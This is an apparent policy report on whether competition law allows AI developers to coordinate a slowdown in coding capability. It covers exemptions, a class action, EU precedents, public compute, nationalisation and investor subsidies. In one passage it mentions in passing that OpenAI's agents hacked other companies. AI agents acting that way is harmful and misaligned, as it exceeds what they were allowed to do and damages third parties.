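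Government mediation doesn't necessarily protect companies from competition law. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant it. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump's support makes a federal lawsuit over those meetings unlikely, but it wouldn't protect the companies if they agreed there to stop improving their coding models.

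Mediation under the Defense Production Act would give companies stronger legal protection. Section 708 allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A president could try to use it for a pacing agreement without waiting for Congress, but would have to believe that slowing AI served national defence. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

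### What a statutory exemption could cover

Only Congress can give developers lasting protection from everyone who might sue. In 2015 it exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI. The draft would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk, but the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the idea because warnings about dangerous models may be urgent. However, the draft would probably not cover a pact on coding, because a promise not to sell something isn't information or, in any ordinary sense, assistance.

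Congress once exempted competitors from antitrust law so that they could jointly limit something popular. In the 1980s, American television networks said antitrust law prevented them from agreeing to show less violence, and each risked losing viewers if it cut back alone. A 1990 law gave the industry three years to develop voluntary guidelines together, and three networks published joint standards in 1992. Congress was evidently not satisfied, because in 1996 it required new televisions to include a chip that let parents block violent programmes.

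The television exemption was narrow and expired on schedule, which is encouraging evidence of what Congress can do, but how companies used it is less encouraging. An exemption removes a legal obstacle to an agreement without giving anyone a stronger reason to sign or obey it.

### The argument over a waiver in 2026

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but he wanted them to grant "a narrow waiver" for some safety discussions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A waiver for conversations would be modest compared with the second step of his plan, which includes limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination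 were "legally challenging".

Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving the public confidence in its safety. He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Developers can already admit outside evaluators and compare test results, so Altman is right about those measures, but he did not say that developers could lawfully agree on a speed limit.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. This is a much larger request than a waiver for conversations, which the most prominent antitrust officials had already been unenthusiastic about.

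FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was friendlier. He thought existing law left enough room for safety work, but he offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and his department was considering new guidance.

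Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing laws dealt with dangerous or defective products and had no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said that companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law didn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

Kanter's answer works for threat warnings and joint tests, but it doesn't address the problem of a developer that faces the competitive penalty. If Kanter considers an agreement to go slowly on coding illegitimate, then the law does prohibit the remedy that such a developer needs. Khan's answer is better in principle, because strict liability for dangerous products would apply to every developer, but courts usually hear such cases only after somebody has been harmed.

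Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but thought guidance would be useful. One cited the ruling on the engineers and objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, since companies could then ask them to weigh any other social goal. The Chamber published selected answers without names and gave no count, so they are a sample of expert opinion rather than a proper survey.

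### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Gold (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year, before the public argument began. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The exemption's inclusion in the bill shows that a limited exemption could win support from both parties, at least while it attracted little public attention.

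The provision seems to have dropped out of the bill during later negotiations. In early December, the final text was due within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). It isn't yet clear whether the final bill will include the exemption, but it would be surprising if it did, because lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

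### The class action of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's AI company) in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their evidence includes the employees' statement in July and the public replies of Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis to Amodei on the day his essay appeared.

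The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers, and it doesn't require the plaintiffs to deny that AI is dangerous, which they don't. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The companies would have a good defence for such lobbying anyway, since the Supreme Court has long protected competitors that lobby the government together. Developers can therefore safely ask for a law that holds all of them back from coding, but they can't safely agree among themselves to hold back.

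The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Since a 2007 ruling, a lawsuit must include facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Altman endorsed pacing without naming a speed, and Musk doubted that research would slow. The plaintiffs must also show what they lost. OpenAI did pause some training, but it had its own reasons to do so after its agents hacked other companies.

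Saying everything in public is not a complete defence. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to offer his only rival an end to their price war. The FTC could object without the rival accepting the offer. Amodei's essay is different because he asked for the government's permission, but a chief executive who announced that he would slow down on coding if his rivals did would be taking a real risk.

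News outlets don't seem to have reported a ruling or settlement by early December, and such cases often take a year or more to get past the first motions. The lawsuit looks weak on the known facts, but it may still discourage cooperation because company lawyers now have to assume that someone will sue over anything that resembles a pact.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

The case for an exemption is that the law currently forbids the private agreement most likely to remove the penalty for slowing down alone. If each developer would rather go slowly on a dangerous capability but can't bear that penalty, competition produces a result that none of them wants. Congress could permit a pact only for named dangers, require the members to publish it and let it expire after a few years. Guidance can't protect the members in the same way, because private plaintiffs don't have to follow it.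 An exemption might also be quicker to write than a ban, since Congress wouldn't have to define coding itself.

However, an exemption would let a few rich companies decide which products the public may not have, and profit from the decision. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A pact that cut this by a third would save it about $2 billion every six months, and it would not have to spend the savings on safety. The cigarette makers' profits rose after they all stopped advertising on television. Developers could also be tempted to call a capability dangerous when it mainly threatened their existing products. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

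The objection is strongest against a broad exemption that developers could interpret for themselves. It is much weaker if a public body must approve each agreement, can see the evaluators' reports and can end the agreement at any time. An exemption for an agreement on a dangerous capability would be worth having under those conditions. It would also be close to regulation, and a Congress willing to supervise such an agreement could also bind developers that refused to sign. An exemption only for safety conversations would do little harm, but developers hardly need it and it would not change the penalty.

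### The European carmakers' other agreement

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $6.7 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

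In 2021 the Commission applied this rule to three carmakers that had agreed not to make their diesel engines cleaner than the law required. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. More AdBlue meant cleaner exhaust but required a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills, and assured one another that none would clean exhaust beyond the minimum standard, although they had the technology to do so.

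The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel for restricting technical development without any price fixing or division of the market. It reduced the fines because the question was new, which would no longer be true for a pact to slow AI.

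The carmakers held back a benefit to public health, whereas AI developers would be holding back something they considered dangerous. EU law can take some account of this difference, because an agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and that everyone would benefit from less pollution.

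AI developers would have a harder time meeting those conditions. The washing-machine buyers could still get a machine that worked, and it cost them less to run. A company that pays for a coding model would get a worse one in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, a benefit that is shared with everyone else and harder to measure than savings on an electricity bill. The Commission might accept an agreement to delay one demonstrably dangerous ability until safeguards were ready, but it would be much less likely to accept a general promise to neglect coding.

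## Could publicly funded compute replace compute bought with revenue?

An agreement to hold back coding is hard to reconcile with competition law, but a government can pay for developers' compute without asking competitors to agree on anything. Public compute is compute that a government pays for and allocates by public criteria, such as scientific merit. Sovereign compute is compute that a state owns or controls on its territory to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

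Most governments give compute to universities or plan to rent it to whoever can pay. A cautious developer that has given up its coding revenue gains little from either.

### Who gets the compute?

Compute for universities and public-interest researchers doesn't go to either developer in the model, so A, which gave up coding, still has 0.64 times as much compute as B. If the researchers publish better training methods, A can use them to do more with fewer chips, but B can use them too.

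A government could instead grant compute to frontier developers on a condition, such as going slowly on coding. How much this helps A depends on whether B gets the grant too. If both get a grant worth 10% of what B buys, A's compute rises only from 0.64 to 0.70 of B's. If B refuses the condition and gets nothing, the same grant raises A's compute to 0.83 of B's, and a grant of 20% makes them equal, though A still earns less. So if every developer can easily meet the condition, such as by publishing test results, most of the money does nothing to reduce the penalty.

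A publicly owned frontier developer would not need revenue, because taxpayers would pay for its chips. It could neglect coding for years and still train large models. But A and B would still depend on revenue from their customers, and A would fall behind B as before.

The public developer could change this by giving away a good coding model. If B lost half its coding revenue to the free model, A's compute would settle at 0.79 of B's, as it would under a tax that took half of all coding revenue. Giving up the capability would then mean forgoing less revenue. However, the government would be spreading the capability that the cautious developer wanted to hold back, and B might work even harder on coding to stay ahead of the free model.

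Sovereign data centres that rent to private developers work much like any cloud company, so B rents more than A because it has more revenue. If the state builds sooner or more cheaply than private investors would have, both developers get more compute for their money and the flywheel turns faster. A state that wants reliable tenants on long contracts may also prefer B, whose revenue is growing.

### American programmes

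The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pools computing time, data and models from federal agencies and companies for American researchers and students. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It has since supported more than 800 projects, with help from over 25 companies, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026, NSF set up a centre to run it, but Congress hasn't yet made the programme permanent.

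NSF is also spending $100 million on up to 10 regional hubs. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every two days in the first half of 2026. NSF's share will pay for coordination and training, and states, universities, companies and donors are supposed to help pay for the machines.

Even if Congress funded NAIRR fully, it would be small compared with what Anthropic spends on compute. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion for NAIRR over six years, or about $430 million a year. In early 2026 Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $17.9 billion a year on compute, roughly 40 times as much.

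The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, has far more funding. It is led by the Energy Department and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that twenty federal agencies have committed a total of more than $5 billion. Only part of that is for compute. NSF's contribution, for example, includes more than $400 million for test beds and $100 million for scientific datasets. Even if all $5 billion went to compute, it would cover less than four months of Anthropic's compute bill.

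Genesis funds projects chosen by competition, none of which is to build a general-purpose frontier model. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Genesis received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year, and the teams usually keep the rights to what they invent. In October the Energy Department gave $159 million to 12 of the larger projects, in fields such as fusion, rare-earth mining and particle physics, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

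The programme's first supercomputer, Lux, opened in Tennessee in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AMD chips. Genesis projects get half of its time, and the rest is for sale, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. The Genesis half is about 14 million chip-hours a year. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, OpenAI's 2025 capacity of 1.9 gigawatts could supply that many chip-hours in about ten hours. This comparison slightly understates what Lux provides, because its chips are newer and faster than most of OpenAI's were.

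The Energy Department has announced a much larger machine in Illinois, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Solstice could make a real difference if the department devoted all of those chips to one cautious developer, but it intends the machine for science.

Some public money also flows into the flywheel. Genesis researchers can choose among frontier models through a government gateway, which FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes as a way to start work without waiting for procurement. If the government pays for that use, the developers with the most popular models earn the most from it. California is also a customer of a frontier developer, having negotiated a 50% discount on Claude for its state agencies.

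### California's missing supercomputer

California's SB 53 called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing resource. CalCompute has no chips yet, and the state left it out of the budget in a May 2026 review. An independent group then organised the planning consortium, with the approval of the agency that was supposed to do it. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the consortium includes researchers from seven universities and will publish its findings by 1 January.

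On 16 November the same agency recommended that the state own and run CalCompute, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. The funding would come from a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside verification organisations. If five developers each paid $50 million in fees, an illustrative figure, a 10% surcharge would raise $25 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 1,400 chips year-round, which is enough to test models but far too few to train a frontier model.

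### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers and smaller companies computing time through competitions. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. That year, the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The UK AI Security Institute has priority access.

The EU has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that help start-ups, smaller companies and researchers use AI. Germany's JUPITER is the most powerful, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places it among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. The EU and its member states buy such machines through EuroHPC, whose next one on that scale is due in 2027.

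The planned "AI gigafactories" would be much larger. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, funded by up to €10 billion of EU and national money and at least €20 billion from private investors. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that each of the four smaller sites must start with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory and later triple its capacity. The three larger sites would start with up to twice as many and grow to at least four times as many.

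Private companies must finance the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which the EU won't own. The EU and member states promise to buy part of each gigafactory's computing time once it opens. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match it, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Public bodies can then allocate the time they have bought, while the operators sell the rest to anyone.

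The operators' customers may include the American cloud companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The tender lets these companies act as large early customers and keep control of the services they run in the gigafactories. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, thinks they may be the only companies with enough demand to make the gigafactories profitable. If they rent the space, European public money will have made it less risky to build more capacity for the existing frontier race, the opposite of what a cautious developer needs.

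Bidders doubt there is enough European demand. Very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models, according to industry sources in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting. They also complain that public funding covers only chips, so companies must pay for buildings, electricity and staff. Companies often complain like this to get a larger subsidy, but some have acted on their doubts. Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos left a German bid a few weeks before the deadline, according to a Handelsblatt report in Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*.

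### A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a state renting compute to a frontier developer. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42, an Emirati technology company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. A preliminary deal reported at the time would have let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about four-fifths of them going to American companies.

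The United Arab Emirates gets data centres, jobs and a close relationship with American developers. OpenAI gets compute that it doesn't have to finance alone, and the announced plan doesn't require it to slow down in return. If OpenAI is B, the project strengthens the flywheel without helping A.

### The programmes next to one developer

The table compares each programme's hardware with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025. The power figures for new or unbuilt machines assume 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use older chips that need less power. The table omits NAIRR because that programme mostly borrows time on other organisations' machines.

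| Programme | Chips | Power in megawatts | Share of OpenAI's 2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| UK AI Research Resource: Isambard-AI | 5,448 | about 5 | 0.3% |
| Genesis Mission: Lux | about 4,000 | about 8 | 0.4% |
| EU AI factories: JUPITER | about 24,000 | about 16 | 0.8% |
| Genesis Mission: Solstice (planned) | 100,000 | about 200 | 11% |
| EU gigafactories, first phase, if all seven open | about 240,000 | about 480 | 25% |
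| Stargate UAE (planned) | about 500,000 | 1,000 | 53% |

The computers that public bodies already run are tiny compared with OpenAI's, and the larger projects are still only planned. OpenAI will also have much more compute by the time those projects open. If frontier compute doubles every year, a gigafactory designed in mid-2026 that opens in late 2028 will be about a fifth as large, relative to the frontier, as it seemed when it was designed.

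Public bodies will control only part of the gigafactories' capacity. If their share of computing time matched the 34% of equipment costs they cover, they would control about 80,000 chips across the seven sites in the first phase. That is about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, and the EU and 18 countries would have to divide it among their universities, start-ups and public agencies.

### What a 10% grant would cost

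A tenth of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026 was about $1.8 billion a year. Renting a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 capacity would cost a similar amount, about $2.4 billion a year. This assumes 190 megawatts would power about 136,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, and that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

Rich governments could afford a 10% grant to Anthropic. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion to the first phase of the gigafactories, and member states must at least match it. The combined minimum is about $2.3 billion at the exchange rate used in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026), which would cover the grant for about 15 months.

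The grant would soon become more expensive, though. Once suppliers deliver on Anthropic's five largest compute deals, a tenth of the yearly cost may be about $10.3 billion. If five leading developers accepted the condition and each received that much, the programme would cost more than $50 billion a year, roughly the US Energy Department's budget.

The grant might also be too small to persuade a developer to give up coding revenue. If coding brings in 20% of Anthropic's revenue, which is probably an underestimate, giving it up would cost the company about $6.5 billion a year at its early-2026 revenue rate, or $4.3 billion after subtracting the costs of those sales. A grant covering 10% of Anthropic's compute would replace less than half of that $4.3 billion. To fully compensate the company, the government would have to pay for about a quarter of its compute, not counting the growth investors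 expect from coding.

A smaller grant can still help a developer that already wants to hold back. Such a developer needs only enough compute to stay near its competitors, not full compensation. However, a government can't easily tell which developers want to hold back, and every developer has a reason to claim that it needs full compensation.

### What governments have got for their money before

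The American subsidies for chip factories are a good precedent for conditional grants, partly because of their size. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC accepted grants of up to $6.6 billion, about 10% of the more than $65 billion its Arizona factories would cost. In return TSMC agreed to limit its expansion of advanced production in China for ten years and to share unusually high profits with the government.

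A 10% grant can therefore buy real concessions. But TSMC gave up little, because American export controls and Taiwan's own rules already limited what it could build in China. For a similar price, frontier developers might accept embedded evaluators or publish more of their safety research, but they are much less likely to give up their best-selling product.

India has tried something closer to a compute grant, on a small scale. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a language model for India and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. India gained a domestic developer that might not otherwise have existed. But the grant required Sarvam to build a model, which a start-up would want to do anyway, so the case provides little evidence about whether public compute could persuade a company to hold back.

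When demand exceeds supply, a government that pays for compute may only be outbidding another buyer. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports that Ellen Zegura, NSF's acting head of computer science, expects there to be computing capacity "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of". A shortage does help with the penalty in one way, because a grant that moves existing chips from developer B to developer A lets A catch up without increasing the industry's total compute. If the market had spare capacity, the same grant would speed up A without taking compute from B.

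### Research that customers don't pay for

The strongest case for public compute is that it could support work that benefits everyone, such as independent tests of companies' models. This case has little to do with the competitive penalty. Companies pay for research that leads to products and neglect this other work, and a university lab can't fund it from sales. Zegura argues that researchers don't need the largest machines but must be "in shooting distance" of them to show that an idea would work on a larger scale.

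Public compute could also help enforce other measures. An auditor running a secret coding test on several models needs chips that no developer controls. A few thousand chips may be plenty for this, so CalCompute or a slightly larger Isambard-AI could be useful long before either could support a frontier developer.

Compute alone doesn't let researchers study the most capable models, though. They can download an open model and examine how it works, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret. A programme for safety research would therefore need a right of access to those models as well as chips. A government could make that access a condition of a grant, and providing it would cost a developer far less than giving up coding.

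### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

More than 20 countries jointly fund CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Several groups want a similar laboratory for AI, but their proposals differ greatly.

| Proposal | What it would be | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank (2024) | A European-led laboratory that builds trustworthy frontier AI | €30–35 billion over the first three years |
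| European Commission's gigafactories (2025) | Industry-run data centres, which the Commission called "akin to a CERN for AI" | €20 billion at first; up to €10 billion of public money in the 2026 call |
| European Commission's RAISE pilot (2025) | A network that gives scientists AI expertise and compute | €107 million |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | The only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI | None |

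Of the proposals here, only the Centre for Future Generations' would build a laboratory large enough to compete. Its budget of about $12 billion to $13 billion a year is roughly 70% of Anthropic's compute bill at the early-2026 rate, and would also have to cover buildings and salaries. That would have funded a serious laboratory in 2026, but it is small compared with the $103 billion a year that Anthropic's largest deals may cost.

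The gigafactories now have little in common with CERN, to which they were originally compared. Each is a business that must find customers, whereas CERN's scientists work together on one machine. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that the Commission has halved the planned support for the gigafactories from €20 billion to €10 billion.

The Multinational AGI Consortium proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would remove the penalty completely, because only its joint laboratory would be allowed to build advanced AI. If governments could agree to ban all other developers and enforce the ban, that alone would make A and B level. The laboratory might still make the ban easier to accept, since countries that signed would share the benefits of whatever it built.

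CERN is also a poor model for competing with private AI developers. Proton collisions have no commercial market, so no company was trying to build a better collider while CERN's member states negotiated. They approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008. A public AI laboratory that took 14 years to open would be too late to compete, though building one should be far quicker because it would mostly use standard chips.

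### Would a public developer join the race?

The Human Genome Project resembled a publicly owned AI developer with a private competitor. Governments and charities began it in 1990, with a budget of about $3 billion and a plan to finish in 15 years. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years and sell access to its database. The public project responded by moving its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promising an early draft. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000.

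The public laboratory made the product less lucrative by releasing its own data free every day, which gave customers little reason to keep paying for Celera's. Celera gave up selling its sequence and released the data in 2005. But the public scientists raced too, even without shareholders, because they didn't want a company to control the genome or get the credit.

A public AI developer could easily behave in the same way. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The stated purpose was to build it before China did. In Gan's model of the commercial prize, a fourth competitor nearly doubles the share of compute that each company uses for research. A public developer would have that effect if it wanted to win, but a much smaller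 effect if its charter barred it from going beyond what private companies had already achieved.

The Centre for Future Generations hopes that a well-funded public laboratory would show that safe frontier AI is possible and attract researchers who now work for companies. The laboratory could help even if it never took the lead, for example by finding safety methods that every developer could use. But A would still have to compete with B for customers.

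### Nationalising the developers

A government that took over all the domestic frontier developers could tell each one what to build, so the penalty among them would disappear. In the US, the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners fairly, and Anthropic alone was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A president also couldn't easily take over the developers without Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills on his own, even to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

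Temporary control would be cheaper, and the United States has tried it on a competitive industry. When the country entered the First World War in April 1917, the railway companies promised to run their lines as one national system. They failed to do so, partly because each company still wanted traffic for itself and antitrust law discouraged pooling. By December, freight had piled up along the east coast, and President Wilson took control of the railways.

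Congress guaranteed each railway company its average operating income from the previous three years, however much traffic it carried. A company no longer lost money when the government sent its freight along a competitor's line, so officials could cancel duplicate passenger trains and share freight wagons. The government returned the railways to their owners in 1920, after losing more than $1 billion.

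The guaranteed income removed the railways' competitive penalty, and a similar guarantee could do the same for AI developers. If coding made up 20% of Anthropic's revenue, replacing the lost sales at the third-quarter rate would cost about $13 billion a year for that company alone. Deciding what to guarantee would be harder. The railways were an old industry with fairly steady income, but Anthropic is still growing fast, so shareholders would argue that a guarantee based on past income took away most of what they had paid for.

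In 2024, the researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging Western countries' AI projects into one. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it might provoke China to race harder. It would also give a very small group control of the most powerful technology. This concentration of power seems the best objection to nationalisation, and it becomes stronger as the models improve. A government that owned the only frontier developer would have no private competitor to expose its mistakes.

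### Slow delivery and political control

Companies build data centres faster than most governments can choose a site for one. The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025 and expected to select them by the end of that year, but it did not open the call for bids until July 2026. The first deadline was 12 November, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported an extension to 3 December after no bids had arrived. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders often wait until the last moment.

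ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts. The deadline for the smaller sites is now 4 February 2027. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for the larger ones has moved again, to 30 December. Operators have up to 18 months after signing a contract to open their sites, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Even if they sign in mid-2027, some sites may not open until the end of 2028.

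Governments can be quicker when they buy a standard machine and put it in an existing laboratory. The Energy Department opened Lux a little over a year after agreeing to build it with AMD. A conditional grant could be quicker still, because the government could pay a developer's cloud bill instead of building a machine.

Political control is a more serious problem, because a developer that relies on public compute gives the government a way to punish it. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses. If the government had also supplied a tenth of Anthropic's compute, it could have threatened to withdraw that too.

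Contracts that fix the amount and conditions for several years and leave decisions to an independent board can reduce the risk but not remove it. The US government promised Intel billions in grants for chip factories, and in 2025 the Trump administration persuaded the company to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for the money not yet paid. Intel agreed, but a company waiting for billions from the government is in a weak position to refuse.

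## Could investors who put safety before returns carry the cost?

A mission-aligned investor accepts lower or later returns so that a developer can keep to its stated public purpose. This investor can act without a vote in Congress or competitors' consent. In the two-developer model, if A gives up coding and an investor pays for the compute that A's revenue no longer covers, A stays level with B.

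The investor would have to replace the forgone income every year, because B keeps earning it. The investor would also have to accept that its shares are worth less than shares in a developer that sells everything it can.

### What a 20% shortfall costs

Anthropic put its third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion in its amended prospectus, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, losing 20% of its revenue would mean losing $13.6 billion a year. Anthropic would save the cost of serving those customers, along with partner fees and marketing, so at its margin in the first half of the year, it would be about $9 billion a year worse off.

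That is the cost if Anthropic stops growing. If its revenue doubled, the yearly bill would double too. An endowment that paid out 5% a year would need $180 billion to cover even the present shortfall.

The lower valuation could cost shareholders far more. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so if its value fell in line with revenue, its owners would lose $400 billion on paper. Anthropic would also have to sell 25% more shares to raise the same sum. A mission-aligned investor could prevent the extra share sales by paying the old price. On the $79.4 billion that Anthropic raised in its November share sale, that would have meant a gift of about $16 billion.

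Cheap loans are another option. thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade and that its junior debt seems to trade at around 8.5%. A lender that charged 3% instead would save Anthropic $9 billion a year on a loan of about $164 billion. Unlike a donor, the lender might get its money back, but it would give up that $9 billion a year in interest and could lose the loan.

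### Who has that much money?

The table shows how long various sources of money would last if they paid $9 billion a year and earned nothing on the rest. The founders' figure assumes that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns 1.5% of the company, a little less than the stake implied by press estimates of their wealth in 2025. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026).

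| Source of money | Approximate size | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gift to the Future of Life Institute (2021) | $665 million | 27 days |
| All grants by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, from its start to 2025 | $4 billion | 5 months |
| OpenAI Foundation's spending commitment (2025) | $25 billion | 3 years |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI (October 2025) | $130 billion | 14 years |
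| Shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged | $168 billion | 19 years |
| Norway's sovereign wealth fund | $2 trillion | More than 200 years |

The established AI-safety philanthropies are far too small to carry the cost. Coefficient Giving is the largest, and most of the $4 billion it has granted went to causes such as global health. It can pay for research and advocacy, but all its grants to date would cover less than six months of Anthropic's shortfall.

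The two large fortunes in the middle of the table consist mostly of shares in the developers. If Anthropic gave up coding, its founders' shares would lose value just when the company needed the money. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. The OpenAI Foundation has promised its $25 billion to health research and protecting society against AI risks, and it could hardly justify using OpenAI shares to support OpenAI's main competitor.

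A subsidy to Anthropic would also benefit its other shareholders, including Amazon and Google. US charities may invest in a company to further a charitable purpose, but not simply to enrich its owners. A foundation would probably have to get something in return, such as published safety research.

The founders could help more directly by accepting a lower share price. If they intend to give away 80% of their wealth, most of their loss would fall on the charities that would have received the money. But under the assumption above, they own only about a tenth of the company, and most of the other owners have made no such promise.

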